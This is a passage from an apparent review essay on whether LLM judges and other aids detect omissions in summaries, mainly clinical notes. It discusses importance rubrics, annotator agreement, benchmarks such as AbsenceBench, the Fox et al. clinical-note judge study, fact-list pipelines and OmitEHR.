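The experts' comments help explain the differences. Asked how important it was to mention the broader context of an astrophysics study, the five raters gave scores of 1, 1, 3, 3 and 4. They seem to have been imagining different readers, since those who gave the lowest score thought expert readers would already know the context, while others considered it important for interpreting the findings.

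All three physicians gave the highest rating to a trial's main outcome and main intervention, so a reader can confidently object to a trial summary that leaves out the main outcome. To confirm that a summary is the best possible, a checker also needs weights for less central information, such as how the researchers selected participants, which the physicians rated 2, 1 and 4.

### Does a rubric reveal importance or stipulate it?

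Fox and colleagues needed stable grades of importance so that their tests of LLM judges could separate serious omissions from minor ones. When two language models graded the same details without a rubric, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.177. With a written rubric, agreement between two graders reached 0.662.

But Fox and colleagues note that the graders and the items had changed too. Successive generations of one model family graded 171 items without a rubric, while models from two different families graded 683 items with it. Using different families is unlikely to have made agreement easier, but the new items may have. The rubric probably accounts for much of the increase, though this comparison can't show how much.

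A rubric could raise agreement by helping graders express a view they already share, or by giving them a view to apply. In one comparison, grades from the same model family with and without the rubric agreed at a kappa of 0.39, and the grades with the rubric were more severe. If the rubric had only removed random inconsistency, we would not expect the grades to move so clearly in one direction, so it probably supplied at least part of the standard.

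Two clinicians later applied the rubric to separate sets of findings. Their grades matched the existing ones in 25 of 32 cases and were one grade away in the rest. This is good evidence that clinicians can apply the rubric consistently. Researchers could test whether it reflects what clinicians already agree is important by asking several of them to write rubrics independently and comparing the resulting grades.

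An older experiment on hate speech shows more clearly that instructions can create agreement. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), 60 people, randomly divided into three groups, labelled the same 200 posts. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.20 in the group that gave its own opinions, 0.15 in the group given only a short definition, and 0.78 in the group given detailed guidelines. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the last group began with more similar opinions. The guidelines led its members to apply the same standard, whatever they personally believed, and different detailed guidelines might have produced equally high agreement on different labels.

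Some recent methods openly stipulate which facts are important. In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026), experts decide which facts an answer must contain, should contain or should avoid, and a language model only checks whether each one is present. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025), Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues have a language model assign the importance labels too, which saves work but leaves nobody clearly responsible for the choice.

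Stipulating a list of what a summary must include is reasonable when an institution such as a hospital needs one standard for all its notes. But high agreement among checkers then shows only that the standard is clear, not that it covers everything patients need.

### Stating the reader and the purpose

Some disagreement about importance disappears once people know who the summary is for. Suppose two pharmacists and two appointment clerks each write a two-fact summary of the same consultation. Both pharmacists choose the same two facts about medicines, and both clerks choose the same two dates, so the only disagreement is between the groups. In the resulting pyramid, all four facts have a weight of 2, so any two of them make an optimal summary. A summary with only the medicines would get full marks despite being useless to a clerk, and so would one with a medicine and a date, which serves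 neither group fully.

Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of a narrower task in *Neural Text Summarization*. Annotators summarized 100 news articles, which averaged 16.6 sentences, and highlighted the sentences they had relied on. In one condition they included whatever they considered most important, while in the other their summaries had to answer three given questions about each article.

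| Annotators who chose the sentence | Sentences per article, no questions | Sentences per article, three questions |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 5.413 | 4.524 |
| At least three | 0.627 | 1.392 |
| All five | 0.028 | 0.251 |

Without questions, all five annotators agreed on only about three sentences in total across the 100 articles. With questions, they agreed on about 25. Without questions, the annotators together highlighted 5.4 different sentences per article, not far below the roughly 6.6 expected if they had each picked the same number at random. With questions, they highlighted 4.5, compared with about 7.4 expected by chance, so their choices overlapped much more.

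A specific request also seems to reduce how much a text must contain. Wanner and colleagues had GPT-4o label facts as vital or merely useful for answering a query. It labelled about 41% as vital for open-ended requests such as "Tell me about George Washington", but 26% for questions with a single answer, such as how many planets are in the solar system. These labels come from one model, so they don't show whether people would agree on which facts are vital.

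Instructions about importance may also help. In the study of product reviews, raters agreed more on relevance in a second round, after the researchers had standardized how to judge importance.

Annotators can still disagree when they are given a purpose. Even with three questions to answer, the five annotators unanimously chose only about one sentence for every four articles. They may have found the same answer in different sentences, which would make their disagreement about content look larger than it was. But other workers had already chosen the questions for each article, so some of the disagreement about importance may have shifted from choosing sentences to choosing questions.

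## Controlled tests: do judges notice what is missing?

People who disagree about what a text should include can still agree that a fact is in one version and missing from another. Researchers can therefore test reviewers without first settling what the text should include. They delete a fact from one copy, add or alter a fact in another, and compare how often a reviewer notices each change.

### Deleted lines, with the original at hand

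In the easiest version of the test, the reviewer gets both texts. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave language models an original document and a copy missing about 10% of its lines, and asked them to list the omitted lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and records of changes to software code. A simple program can do this perfectly by comparing the two versions.

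The researchers measured success with F1, which combines the share of missing lines that the model lists with the share of listed lines that are really missing. A model that copied out a whole poem would list every missing line, but 90% of its answer would be wrong, so its F1 would be about 18%.

The best average across the three kinds of document was 71.2%, from Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode. It scored 95.4% on numbers but only 30.9% on code, where no model exceeded 40%. For comparison, Fu and colleagues also gave three models copies with extra lines, inserted at the same rate as the deletions:

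| Model | Deletions, poems | Deletions, code | Insertions, poems | Insertions, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5% | 35.7% | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8% | 29.0% | 99.5% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.2% | 31.3% | 99.5% | 92.1% |

The average difference is 57 percentage points. But the extra lines were about Harry Potter, and the prompt included this information, so the models could find the lines by topic without comparing the two versions. The difference would probably have been smaller if the extra lines had matched the style of the original.

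Fu and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from attention, the mechanism that lets a language model draw on earlier parts of its input. Each piece of text has a key, a set of numbers that the mechanism uses to find it. Unlike an inserted line, the gap left by a deleted line has no key. The deleted line is still in the original, but the model can recognize it as missing only by establishing that nothing in the copy matches it.

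To test this explanation, they marked each gap with the words "missing line". Average scores rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. These gains fit the explanation, but a marker also shows where to look, which would help a human reader too. Even with markers, the best score on code was 64.9%, so unmarked gaps can't be the only difficulty.

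Reasoning before answering helped less, raising the average from 66.9% to 69.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 63.6% to 71.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. But Fu and colleagues caution that a model could solve this test and still handle omissions badly elsewhere, because the test covers only exact lines. A summary rewords its source and leaves most of it out, so a complete list of what is missing would be nearly as long as the source.

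### Missing entries in answer keys

Chen and colleagues tested whether models detect faults in answer keys, which should list every correct answer to a question. In one kind of task, the model receives 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and the key should list every word that fits. In another, the key should list every word that the dictionary database WordNet gives for a particular meaning. The researchers added wrong entries to some keys and removed correct entries from others. Models detected the wrong entries six to seven times as often as the omissions.

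A reviewer that always reported an omission would catch every one, so Chen and colleagues also measured how often the models reported faults in correct keys. Subtracting this rate from the detection rate gives a net figure:

| Keys | Wrong entries, net detection | Omissions, net detection |
|---|---|---|
| Words that fit a rule | +30 points | +9 points |
| Words with a given meaning | +20 points | −27 points |

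The figure is negative because the models reported omissions in correct WordNet keys at a higher rate than they detected planted omissions. Some of the reports on correct keys may have been right, because WordNet lacks some synonyms. The keys with a rule don't have this problem, because a program can compute the complete list. For those keys, net detection was still much lower for omissions than for wrong entries, even though the models were shown all 15 words. The 95% interval for omissions (−1 to 20 points) includes zero.

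Another experiment, by Chen and colleagues, suggests that reasoning could help when there is such a rule. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1 had an F1 of 0.93 for judging single words and 0.67 for listing all the words that fit. With reasoning, the two scores were almost equal, at 0.98. For Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning reduced the gap between the scores from 0.08 to about 0.04. The researchers think reasoning helps by letting a model apply the rule to one word at a time. A model that can write the complete list could then find omissions by comparing its list with the key, but this experiment did not test reviewing lists.

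Reasoning helped less reliably when models had to write software tests from a description of what a program should do. With reasoning, the gap between judging programs and writing tests for them fell from 0.27 to 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.8, but GPT-5.1 did not improve. Choosing facts for a summary is more like this task, because it also usually lacks a short rule.

### Clinical notes with one known fault

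Fox and colleagues tested LLM judges on clinical notes, which reword and condense a consultation. They first looked for correct notes to use as a standard. Two public collections pair transcripts with notes written by clinicians, but all 98 notes the researchers audited differed materially from their transcripts. The notes averaged 10.7 material discrepancies in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Using them as an answer key would count many correct notes as wrong and some wrong ones as correct.

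They therefore built their own standard from the transcripts:

1. A language model listed the facts in a transcript without seeing the note, and three models criticized the list.
2. The researchers repaired the note so that it recorded the core facts on the list. This became the clean note.
3. They made a flawed copy by deleting one fact, or by adding or altering one.
4. For each deletion, a panel of models from different families checked that the intended text was gone and that the note still read naturally.

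They tested the first step on consultations they had written themselves. It recovered 646 of 650 known facts, counting only the 27 of 30 lists that passed the critics.

Deleting a fact was harder than expected, because clinical notes often repeat facts. Of the 1,791 facts the researchers located in the clean notes, 32% appeared in more than one place. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the panel's check. Most of the others failed because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally. The researchers therefore also kept omissions that leave a trace, such as a deleted examination finding that is still mentioned in the note's conclusion.

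Each pair in the main set consists of a flawed note and its clean version. There are 293 pairs with an omission and 202 with a commission. The set has 112 clean notes, so several flawed notes can share one.

### Scoring with and without the clean note

The first measure is paired discrimination. The judge scores the flawed note and the clean note separately, and the researchers compare the scores:

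$$\text{paired discrimination} = P(\text{flawed note scores lower}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{tie}).$$

A perfect judge gets a paired discrimination of 1, and a judge that guesses or gives every note the same score gets 0.5. The judge that did best on omissions gave the flawed note a lower score in about 43% of pairs and the same score in 41%. Ties count as half, so its paired discrimination was about 0.43 + 0.205, or 0.63.

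In a clinic, nobody has a clean version for comparison. The judge reads one note and either flags it or doesn't, so two other rates matter. The detection rate is the share of flawed notes it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean notes it flags. A judge that flags 40% of all notes at random has a detection rate and a false-alarm rate of 40%, so its flags don't help distinguish flawed notes from clean ones. Fox and colleagues call detection usable if it exceeds the false-alarm rate by more than chance would explain and the false-alarm rate is at most 10%.

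A third measure, the area under the curve (AUC), covers every possible cut-off for flagging a note. It is the probability that a randomly chosen flawed note scores worse than a randomly chosen clean one, counting ties as half. Unlike in paired discrimination, the two notes can come from different consultations. For both measures, 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### Eight judges, one asymmetry

The eight main judges used the same GPT-family model but differed in three ways. The prompt asked some judges to check only faithfulness, and others to also check whether anything important was missing. Some answered yes or no, while others gave a score from 0 to 10. The researchers asked some judges once and others eight times, averaging the eight answers after limiting the influence of extreme ones.

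| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired, commissions | Paired, omissions | Omissions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Both | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
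| Both | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Both | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Both | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Paired discrimination was between 0.79 and 0.94 for commissions and between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions. Half the judges were told to check only faithfulness, so it is not surprising that they missed omissions. The judges that were also told to look for missing information did little better on omissions, scoring 0.54 to 0.63, compared with 0.79 to 0.94 on commissions.

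None of the eight judges detected omissions in single notes well enough to be useful. The two yes/no judges that looked for missing information flagged about 40% of notes with an omission, but they also flagged nearly a third of the clean ones. After the researchers combined repeated runs on the same note, chance could explain the remaining difference. Changing the cut-off doesn't help much, because the AUC for omissions was between 0.50 and 0.58 for all eight.

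The best judge did somewhat better on critical omissions (0.683) than on peripheral ones (0.568), but both scores were well below the 0.939 for commissions. The judges might be tolerating omissions that don't matter, since the clean notes are more complete than most clinicians' notes, but that wouldn't explain the low score on critical omissions.

The amount that survived in the note mattered too:

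| What remains of the deleted fact | Pairs | Best judge's paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | 0.690 |
| A fragment | 86 | 0.607 |
| A full restatement elsewhere | 57 | 0.526 |

A note that restates the fact elsewhere still contains the information, so a judge has some reason to accept it. Including these pairs makes the overall result for omissions look worse, but excluding them would still leave a large difference between omissions and commissions.

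The planted commissions could also have been unusually easy to spot. Fox and colleagues checked this with MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts in which physicians had labelled errors. The best judge's paired discrimination on those errors was 0.827, lower than its 0.939 on the planted commissions but well above its 0.634 on omissions. Its AUC was 0.811 on the MEDEC errors and 0.575 on omissions. The comparison is imperfect because MEDEC has no transcripts, so the judge had to recognize the errors from medical knowledge alone.

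Another possible bias is that all the commission pairs came from an earlier stage of the project, while most omission pairs were new. With only the new omission pairs included, the difference for the best judge widened slightly, from 0.305 to 0.329, so mixing old and new omissions did not cause the difference.

Other designs showed the same pattern. A judge that scored several general qualities of the note had a paired discrimination of 0.568 on omissions and 0.890 on commissions. The researchers' best handwritten prompt, which focused on omissions and included eight worked examples, reached only 0.639 on omissions and fell to 0.754 on commissions. A method that checked the note fact by fact was the exception.

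### Changes to the prompt that didn't help enough

The table of eight judges already includes three possible remedies. Asking about missing information improved paired discrimination on omissions by 0.052 on average, asking for a score instead of yes or no improved it by 0.053, and asking eight times improved it by 0.036. Together they raised discrimination from 0.500 to 0.634, but they mostly changed how readily the judges flagged notes. Yes/no judges flagged more notes, both flawed and clean, when the prompt mentioned completeness, and switching to scores led judges to flag fewer of both.

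A test on MEDEC shows how a higher detection rate can mislead. Adding an instruction to check that the text was complete raised detection from 87.8% to 96.8%, even though MEDEC's errors are all substitutions rather than omissions. False alarms also rose, from 52.8% to 72.9%. The two prompts had almost the same AUC (0.800 and 0.811), so the judge flagged more texts because its threshold was lower and was no better at telling flawed texts from correct ones.

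The researchers also tried different wordings for a faithfulness judge that they use in their own evaluation work. Its prompt said that omissions were not errors:

| Prompt | Paired, omissions | Omissions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions are not errors | 0.518 | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| That statement deleted | 0.505 | 13.1% | 12.1% |
| Instruction to report omissions | 0.556 | 25.6% | 12.1% |

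An explicit instruction therefore helped, but removing the statement did not. With the instruction, the judge's detection rate for omissions was about twice its false-alarm rate. It missed the usability standard because its false-alarm rate exceeded 10%, a reasonable but somewhat arbitrary limit. A clinic that could tolerate slightly more false alarms might find the flags useful, though the judge would still miss three in four omissions.

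Finally, Fox and colleagues used GEPA, an automated method that rewrites a prompt using explanations of its mistakes and keeps the versions that score better. They reserved 47 consultations for testing the result. A rewritten version of the best judge's prompt passed the acceptance test on 20 other consultations, but it improved paired discrimination on the reserved ones by only 0.004, far less than the normal variation between runs. The winning prompt from an earlier search raised false alarms on 2 of 22 clean notes (9.1%) during development. In the main set, it raised false alarms in 21.9% of clean-note judgements and detected 23.0% of omissions.

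With that prompt, the judge had to list the transcript's facts and then check them one by one. The judges in these searches had little room to do this, because they had no reasoning budget and a limit of 1,024 tokens (word pieces) per answer. The searches therefore show that rewriting prompts didn't help under those conditions, but not whether it would have helped if the judges had been able to reason.

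### More reasoning, another model, and physicians

The reasoning limit affected all eight main judges, not only the searches. Fox and colleagues chose it to reflect the cost and delay a working system can tolerate. On a subset with 131 omissions, they raised the limit for the judge that checked both qualities and answered once with a score. Its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.670. Its discrimination on commissions also rose, but we can't say by how much because the subset had only 20 commission pairs. More reasoning thus helped this judge find omissions, though it still did better on commissions.

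The researchers repeated two of the eight designs with a model from a second family, Gemini, which also did somewhat better. Paired discrimination was 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions, compared with 0.951 and 0.961 on commissions. One of the two Gemini judges detected 19% to 21% of omissions on single notes, with a false alarm rate of 1% to 4%. This meets the study's standard for usable detection, although the judge missed about four in five omissions. The Gemini model could not run without reasoning, so its advantage may come from the reasoning, the model, or both.

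The finding that judges detect commissions much more easily than omissions is therefore better supported than the near-total failure of the eight main judges to detect omissions. It held in two model families, but the number of omissions a judge detects depends on the model and how much it can reason. The evidence for clinical notes also comes mostly from one research team. The team's lead author works for Composo, a company that evaluates AI systems, and the paper recommends better ways of finding omissions, so the company could benefit from a finding that ordinary judges fail. But the researchers reported poor results for a judge they use themselves, and they released their test notes, prompts and judgements for others to check.

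Physicians may not show the same asymmetry. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. They caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. If people find both kinds of error equally hard to catch, the asymmetry comes from how language models work, and better models might not have it.

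But those physicians did not have the source document, while the LLM judges had the transcript. A source lets readers check each statement in a text, so it might have helped the physicians find factual errors more than omissions. The study shows that physicians miss both kinds of error when they review without a source, but not whether people who compare a summary with its source also find commissions easier to detect than omissions. Fox and colleagues did not test people on their notes. In the published studies they collected, human detection rates ranged from about 25% to 92% and varied with the task and with access to the source.

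### A deleted fact and a bad choice of facts

All these tests measure whether a reviewer notices that a particular fact is missing. In the four-fact example with a limit of 25 words, the best summary contains A, B and D. Deleting B leaves A and D, which take only 15 words. A reviewer who notices that B is missing passes the test, and putting B back improves the summary without requiring any cuts.

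Judging whether a summary is the best possible requires comparing it with other summaries. The summary containing A and C, for example, can be improved only by replacing C with B and D. None of the tests includes this kind of fault, where a summary keeps one fact at the expense of others that matter more. Researchers could introduce it by replacing an important fact in a clean note with a less important one of the same length.

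Good results on the existing tests wouldn't show that a judge can weigh what a note omits against what it includes. Poor results are more informative, because a judge can't weigh a missing allergy it doesn't notice. But a judge that fails to spot an omission in one note might still prefer the better note when it sees two side by side. The paired measure doesn't test this, because the judge scores each note separately.

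### When clinicians decide what is missing

Researchers can also ask experts what a text lacks, instead of deleting facts from it. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on chatbot answers to patients' medical questions. This task has no source document, so the judge has to know what a safe answer should contain.

One dataset, MedExpert, has 540 answers to questions about mental health and prenatal care. Clinicians had recorded what each answer omitted and how harmful the omission could be. The researchers counted an answer as incomplete if an omission could cause at least moderate harm, and 34% of the answers met that definition. For a second dataset, HealthBench, clinicians had written lists of what a good answer should include. GPT-4.1 checked 1,281 answers against those lists, and answers that met fewer than 75% of the criteria counted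 as incomplete.

They tested three models with a three-point scale, a five-point scale, and a checklist for each question. On MedExpert, the AUC was between 0.49 and 0.56, so no judge did much better than guessing. On HealthBench, it was at most 0.66 for judges using either scale. The checklist judges scored much higher there because they used the same criteria that determined the correct verdicts.

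Such judges would save clinicians almost no time. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have to read 90% to 92% of all answers, which is no better than choosing answers at random.

Adding worked examples to the prompt made the judges flag more answers as incomplete. With the three-point scale, Llama 3.3 70B's F1 for finding incomplete answers on HealthBench rose from 0.07 to 0.61. DeLucia and colleagues attribute such gains to a change in threshold and describe the AUC as flat. The best AUCs did stay flat, but Llama's rose from 0.53 to 0.63 and GPT-5 Mini's fell from 0.64 to 0.58. The examples therefore helped a judge that had passed nearly every answer, but no judge given them reliably separated complete answers from incomplete ones.

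The study has no planted factual errors, so it can't show whether the judges would have caught those more easily than omissions. It does show that a judge can reach the right verdict for a different reason than the clinician. When judge and clinician both called an answer incomplete, they named the same main omission in only 24.6% of cases. Their reasons overlapped partly in 45.2% and not at all in 30.2%. In one example, about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge wanted advice on when to stop exercising and which conditions make it unsafe.

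When a judge passed an answer that the clinician had called incomplete, it usually showed no awareness of the clinician's concern. When it flagged an answer that the clinician had accepted, it usually asked for details that the clinician considered unnecessary. GPT-5 Mini, one of the three models under test, sorted the cases into these categories, so the exact shares should be read with some caution. Both patterns would lower the AUC, but a judge that overlooks a danger needs help finding it, while one that asks for too much needs information about what the clinician considers important. A second clinician might have agreed with some of the judge's requests, in which case part of the apparent error comes from treating the first clinician's list as complete.

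## Trials of aids: fact lists, learned importance and critiques

A certificate for a summary would have to establish what matters in the source and show that no other summary within the length limit conveys more of it. None of the aids below does both. Each gives the checker part of the evidence, but the checker still has to trust something else.

| Aid | What it gives the checker | What the checker has to trust |
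|---|---|---|
| Fact list | A verdict on each listed fact | The list is complete and grades importance correctly |
| Importance learned from past summaries | A ranking of the source's sentences | Past writers chose well |
| Altered source | Evidence that the summary depends on one fact | The fact is worth asking about |
| Critique | A specific flaw to confirm or reject | The critic would have found any serious flaw |
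| Rival summary | The better of two candidates | The rival is a strong one |

### Listing the facts first

LLM judges did badly on clinical notes when the prompt asked whether anything was missing. Fox and colleagues replaced that open question with a closed question about each fact. Their pipeline has five steps:

1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the clinically important facts. It found about 39 per note.
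2. An audit removes duplicates and unsupported facts, then grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. About 38 remain.
3. A judge decides whether the note contains each fact fully, partly or not at all.
4. The pipeline checks the apparently absent facts again, using quotations to verify the result.
5. It flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

On the main set of test notes, the pipeline flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of clean ones. It flagged 39.7% of the notes where the deleted fact was critical.

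Averaging the verdicts would lose most of this information. One missing fact out of 38 lowers coverage by less than three percentage points, and even clean notes rarely cover the whole list. On a subset of the notes, coverage averaged 95.3% for clean notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. Flagging notes whose coverage fell below a cut-off caught 7.6% of omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. The rule about critical facts used the same verdicts and caught 20.6% at the same rate. The researchers devised the rule after seeing the verdicts on this subset, which could have inflated its result, but it did slightly better on the other omissions (27.8%).

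The pipeline is much better at showing that a note is incomplete than at confirming that it is complete. Suppose half of all notes have an omission. At the rates for the main set, a flagged note has one about 90% of the time, and the flag names the missing fact, so a clinician can look for it in the transcript. A note without a flag still has an omission about 44% of the time.

Even if every verdict were correct, the check would show only that the note satisfies the list. Fox and colleagues also tried a simpler method that lists about 62 facts without auditing them. It flagged 98.7% of clean notes, because even a normal note leaves out some facts when the list is that long. Extending the pipeline's rule to supporting facts raised detection to 59.0%, but it also raised false alarms to 35.7%.

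The low false-alarm rate depends on which facts the audit grades as critical. A physician regraded ten facts that had triggered flags and called only one critical on a first, blind reading, but six after an unblinded review. The physician considered all ten clinically material, so the flags were not trivial, but a different grader could have produced quite different rates.

The test may also favour the pipeline, because the researchers built the test notes from fact lists made in much the same way as the pipeline's. The simpler recipe eases this concern somewhat, since it used different prompts and a different model to list the facts. On the same subset, its paired discrimination on omissions was 0.801, compared with 0.786 for a version of the pipeline without the audit. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the full pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, and sided with the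 pipeline every time. But ten notes is a small sample, and the physician, who also did the regrading, is one of the paper's authors.

### Separate verdicts and more reasoning

Unlike an ordinary judge, the pipeline has a list of facts and gives a verdict on each one. Fox and colleagues tested these two differences separately and also gave several judges more room to reason. The table shows paired discrimination on the same 131 omissions.

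| Method | No reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, one overall score | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| The same prompt with the fact list added | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| Handwritten prompt about omissions | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| Optimized prompt | 0.546 | 0.669 |
| Separate verdict on each fact | 0.786 | not tested |

Adding the list to the ordinary prompt closed roughly a third of the gap between that prompt and separate verdicts. Reasoning helped the ordinary and optimized prompts by 0.10 to 0.12 but barely helped the handwritten one. A judge that had the list and could reason still did worse than one that gave separate verdicts without reasoning. Some of these figures come from a single run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the advantage of separate verdicts is probably too large for chance to explain.

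The optimized prompt, which came from the earliest automated search, tells the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check them one by one. Once the judge had room to do this, it scored nearly every clean note 10 out of 10. This suggested a simple rule of flagging any note that scores below 10 in at least two of three runs.

On the main set, this rule flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of clean ones. It caught 58.9% of critical omissions. A call costs about 5 cents, compared with 45 cents per note for the full pipeline. But a score of 9 doesn't show what is missing, so a clinician would have to reread the note against the transcript. The rule is also hard to adjust, because moving the cut-off down a step reduces false alarms to 0.9% but also cuts detection to 14.3%.

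It isn't clear that the optimized wording produced this result. With the same room to reason, the ordinary prompt had almost identical paired discrimination. Fox and colleagues did not test whether the ordinary prompt would also give clean notes a perfect score. If it would, the same rule might work without any optimization.

Looking for omissions can weaken the check for invented content. Adding a false statement to a note doesn't remove any fact from the list, so the pipeline's coverage score had a paired discrimination of only 0.661 on commissions, compared with 0.978 for the optimized prompt. A clinic using the pipeline would therefore need a separate faithfulness judge.

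### Facts that appear twice

Both methods almost always missed an omission when the note restated the deleted fact elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of these 57 notes, and the optimized prompt flagged four. When no trace of the fact remained, the optimized prompt flagged 80 of 150.

The fault goes undetected because the question is only whether the note contains the finding. If the examination section no longer records it but the doctor's conclusion still mentions it, the correct answer is yes, and a more accurate judge would give the same answer. To catch the fault, the list would also have to include where each fact belongs.

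Whether these notes are inadequate depends on how people read them. In 55 of the 61 such pairs across the whole collection, the surviving statement was under a different heading, where someone who reads only the expected section could miss it. In 37 of the 61, it was in the assessment and plan, so a reader of the whole note would probably find it. An omission is defined as content absent from the summary, so these are misplaced facts rather than omissions. Excluding these pairs raises detection to about 31% for the pipeline and 44% for the optimized prompt.

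### The same methods on real notes

Fox and colleagues then ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial products. A review panel had verified an omission in 87 of them and had no verified finding in the other 174.

| Method | Notes with a verified omission flagged | Other notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Optimized prompt | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Both rates rose because real notes leave out more than the test notes did. The pipeline judged an average of 2.0 facts absent per real note, compared with 1.1 per test note. The panel may have missed omissions in the 174 other notes, so some flags on them may be correct and the true false-alarm rates may be lower.

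With a new cut-off chosen for these notes, the optimized prompt flagged 32.2% of notes with a verified omission and 5.2% of the others. The best ordinary judge, at its original cut-off, flagged 29.9% and 9.8%, so the optimized prompt's main advantage here is fewer false alarms. Nobody adjusted the pipeline's grading for real notes, but in 34 of the 45 cases where it flagged a verified omission, it named the fact the panel had identified, according to an automatic comparison of wording.

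### Learning importance from past summaries

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) estimates importance from what clinicians have included in the past, instead of asking a model to grade it. The system checks the brief hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that describes a patient's stay.

The researchers began with 5,000 admissions to one medical centre, each with a clinician's summary. A language model compared 2.9 million sentences from the patients' records with those summaries. It labelled 5.9% as directly stated in the summary and 30.5% as indirectly related, meaning they supported a claim in the summary but added some detail. The researchers then trained a smaller model to predict, from a sentence and the rest of the record, how likely a clinician would be to include that sentence's content.

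To check a new summary, the system ranks the record's sentences by this probability and takes the top 100. A language model looks for each of the 100 in the summary, and the system lists those the model doesn't find. The model doesn't have to judge importance, and its workload doesn't grow with the length of the record. A check takes under 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents, depending on the language model.

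For the main trial, a language model wrote summaries of 25 admissions. Two clinicians independently reviewed the ten possible omissions that OmitEHR ranked highest and ten from a similar system that used a language model to grade importance.

| Result per summary | OmitEHR | Language model grades importance |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Omissions confirmed by both | 2.84 | 0.68 |

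In 24 of the 25 summaries, OmitEHR found at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed; the other system did so in 12. The two systems' top suggestions did about equally well, and OmitEHR's advantage came from suggestions further down the list.

The advantage is large, but the clinicians may have been too ready to confirm suggestions. The researchers didn't test this by mixing in unimportant or already covered sentences, and each suggestion came with a short explanation from a language model. An equal bias towards both systems could explain the high totals but not the difference between the systems. Only one of the two clinicians confirmed 70 of OmitEHR's 250 suggestions, which is half of those confirmed by at least one.

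A second test gives weaker support for learned importance. On 300 sentences labelled by clinicians, OmitEHR predicted inclusion with an AUC of 0.820, compared with 0.857 for a language model, but the difference could be due to chance. When only directly stated content counted as included, OmitEHR did better on one of the two measures, and the result on the other was inconclusive. The main evidence for OmitEHR is therefore the 25 reviewed summaries.

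None of this shows how many omissions the system misses. To find out, clinicians would have to read entire records, averaging about 580 sentences each. In a larger test, the top 100 sentences contained only 52% of those labelled as included, partly because many records have more than 100 such sentences. The other 48% would never reach the coverage check, so an empty list from OmitEHR would not mean that a summary is complete.

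### Did past writers choose well?

OmitEHR uses what past summaries included as a guide to importance, much as the Pyramid method does with its reference summaries. This can work even if individual writers sometimes omit important facts. Suppose clinicians mention a new blood thinner in 80% of the summaries where it matters and forget it in the rest. A model trained on thousands of summaries can learn that the drug usually belongs in them and flag a summary that leaves it out.

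A model that learns importance from past summaries can't correct an omission that most writers make. If clinicians rarely record that a patient lives alone, the model will rank that fact low, even when it determines whether the patient can safely go home. A new summary that leaves the fact out will look normal. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that past summaries may not contain everything clinically important.

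Some evidence suggests that clinicians' notes leave out a lot. In one of the collections that Fox and colleagues audited, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies between clinicians' notes and the transcripts. We can't judge the hospital summaries from this figure, because they are a different kind of document and the audit used a stricter standard than ordinary practice. But it does mean that a developer should check the old summaries before using them as a standard, for instance by asking the doctors who receive them what they had to look up elsewhere.

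The probability that clinicians include a fact is also an imperfect weight for its importance. They might include two facts equally often, even though omitting one would be inconvenient and omitting the other would be dangerous. A summary that was provably optimal under these weights would match clinicians' past habits but might not meet the patient's needs.

The clinicians also judged each missing sentence without choosing what to cut to make room for it, so under a word limit someone would still have to find a better summary that fits.

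### Changing a fact in the source

COVERAGE-TRACE, the method of Karkehabadi and colleagues, tests whether a summary contains a fact by changing that fact in the source. If a meeting transcript says that nearly three quarters of primary schools did well, the method changes this to "nearly two thirds" and measures how likely a language model is to write the same summary from the altered transcript. That likelihood should fall if the summary says "nearly three quarters" and change less if it says "a large share".

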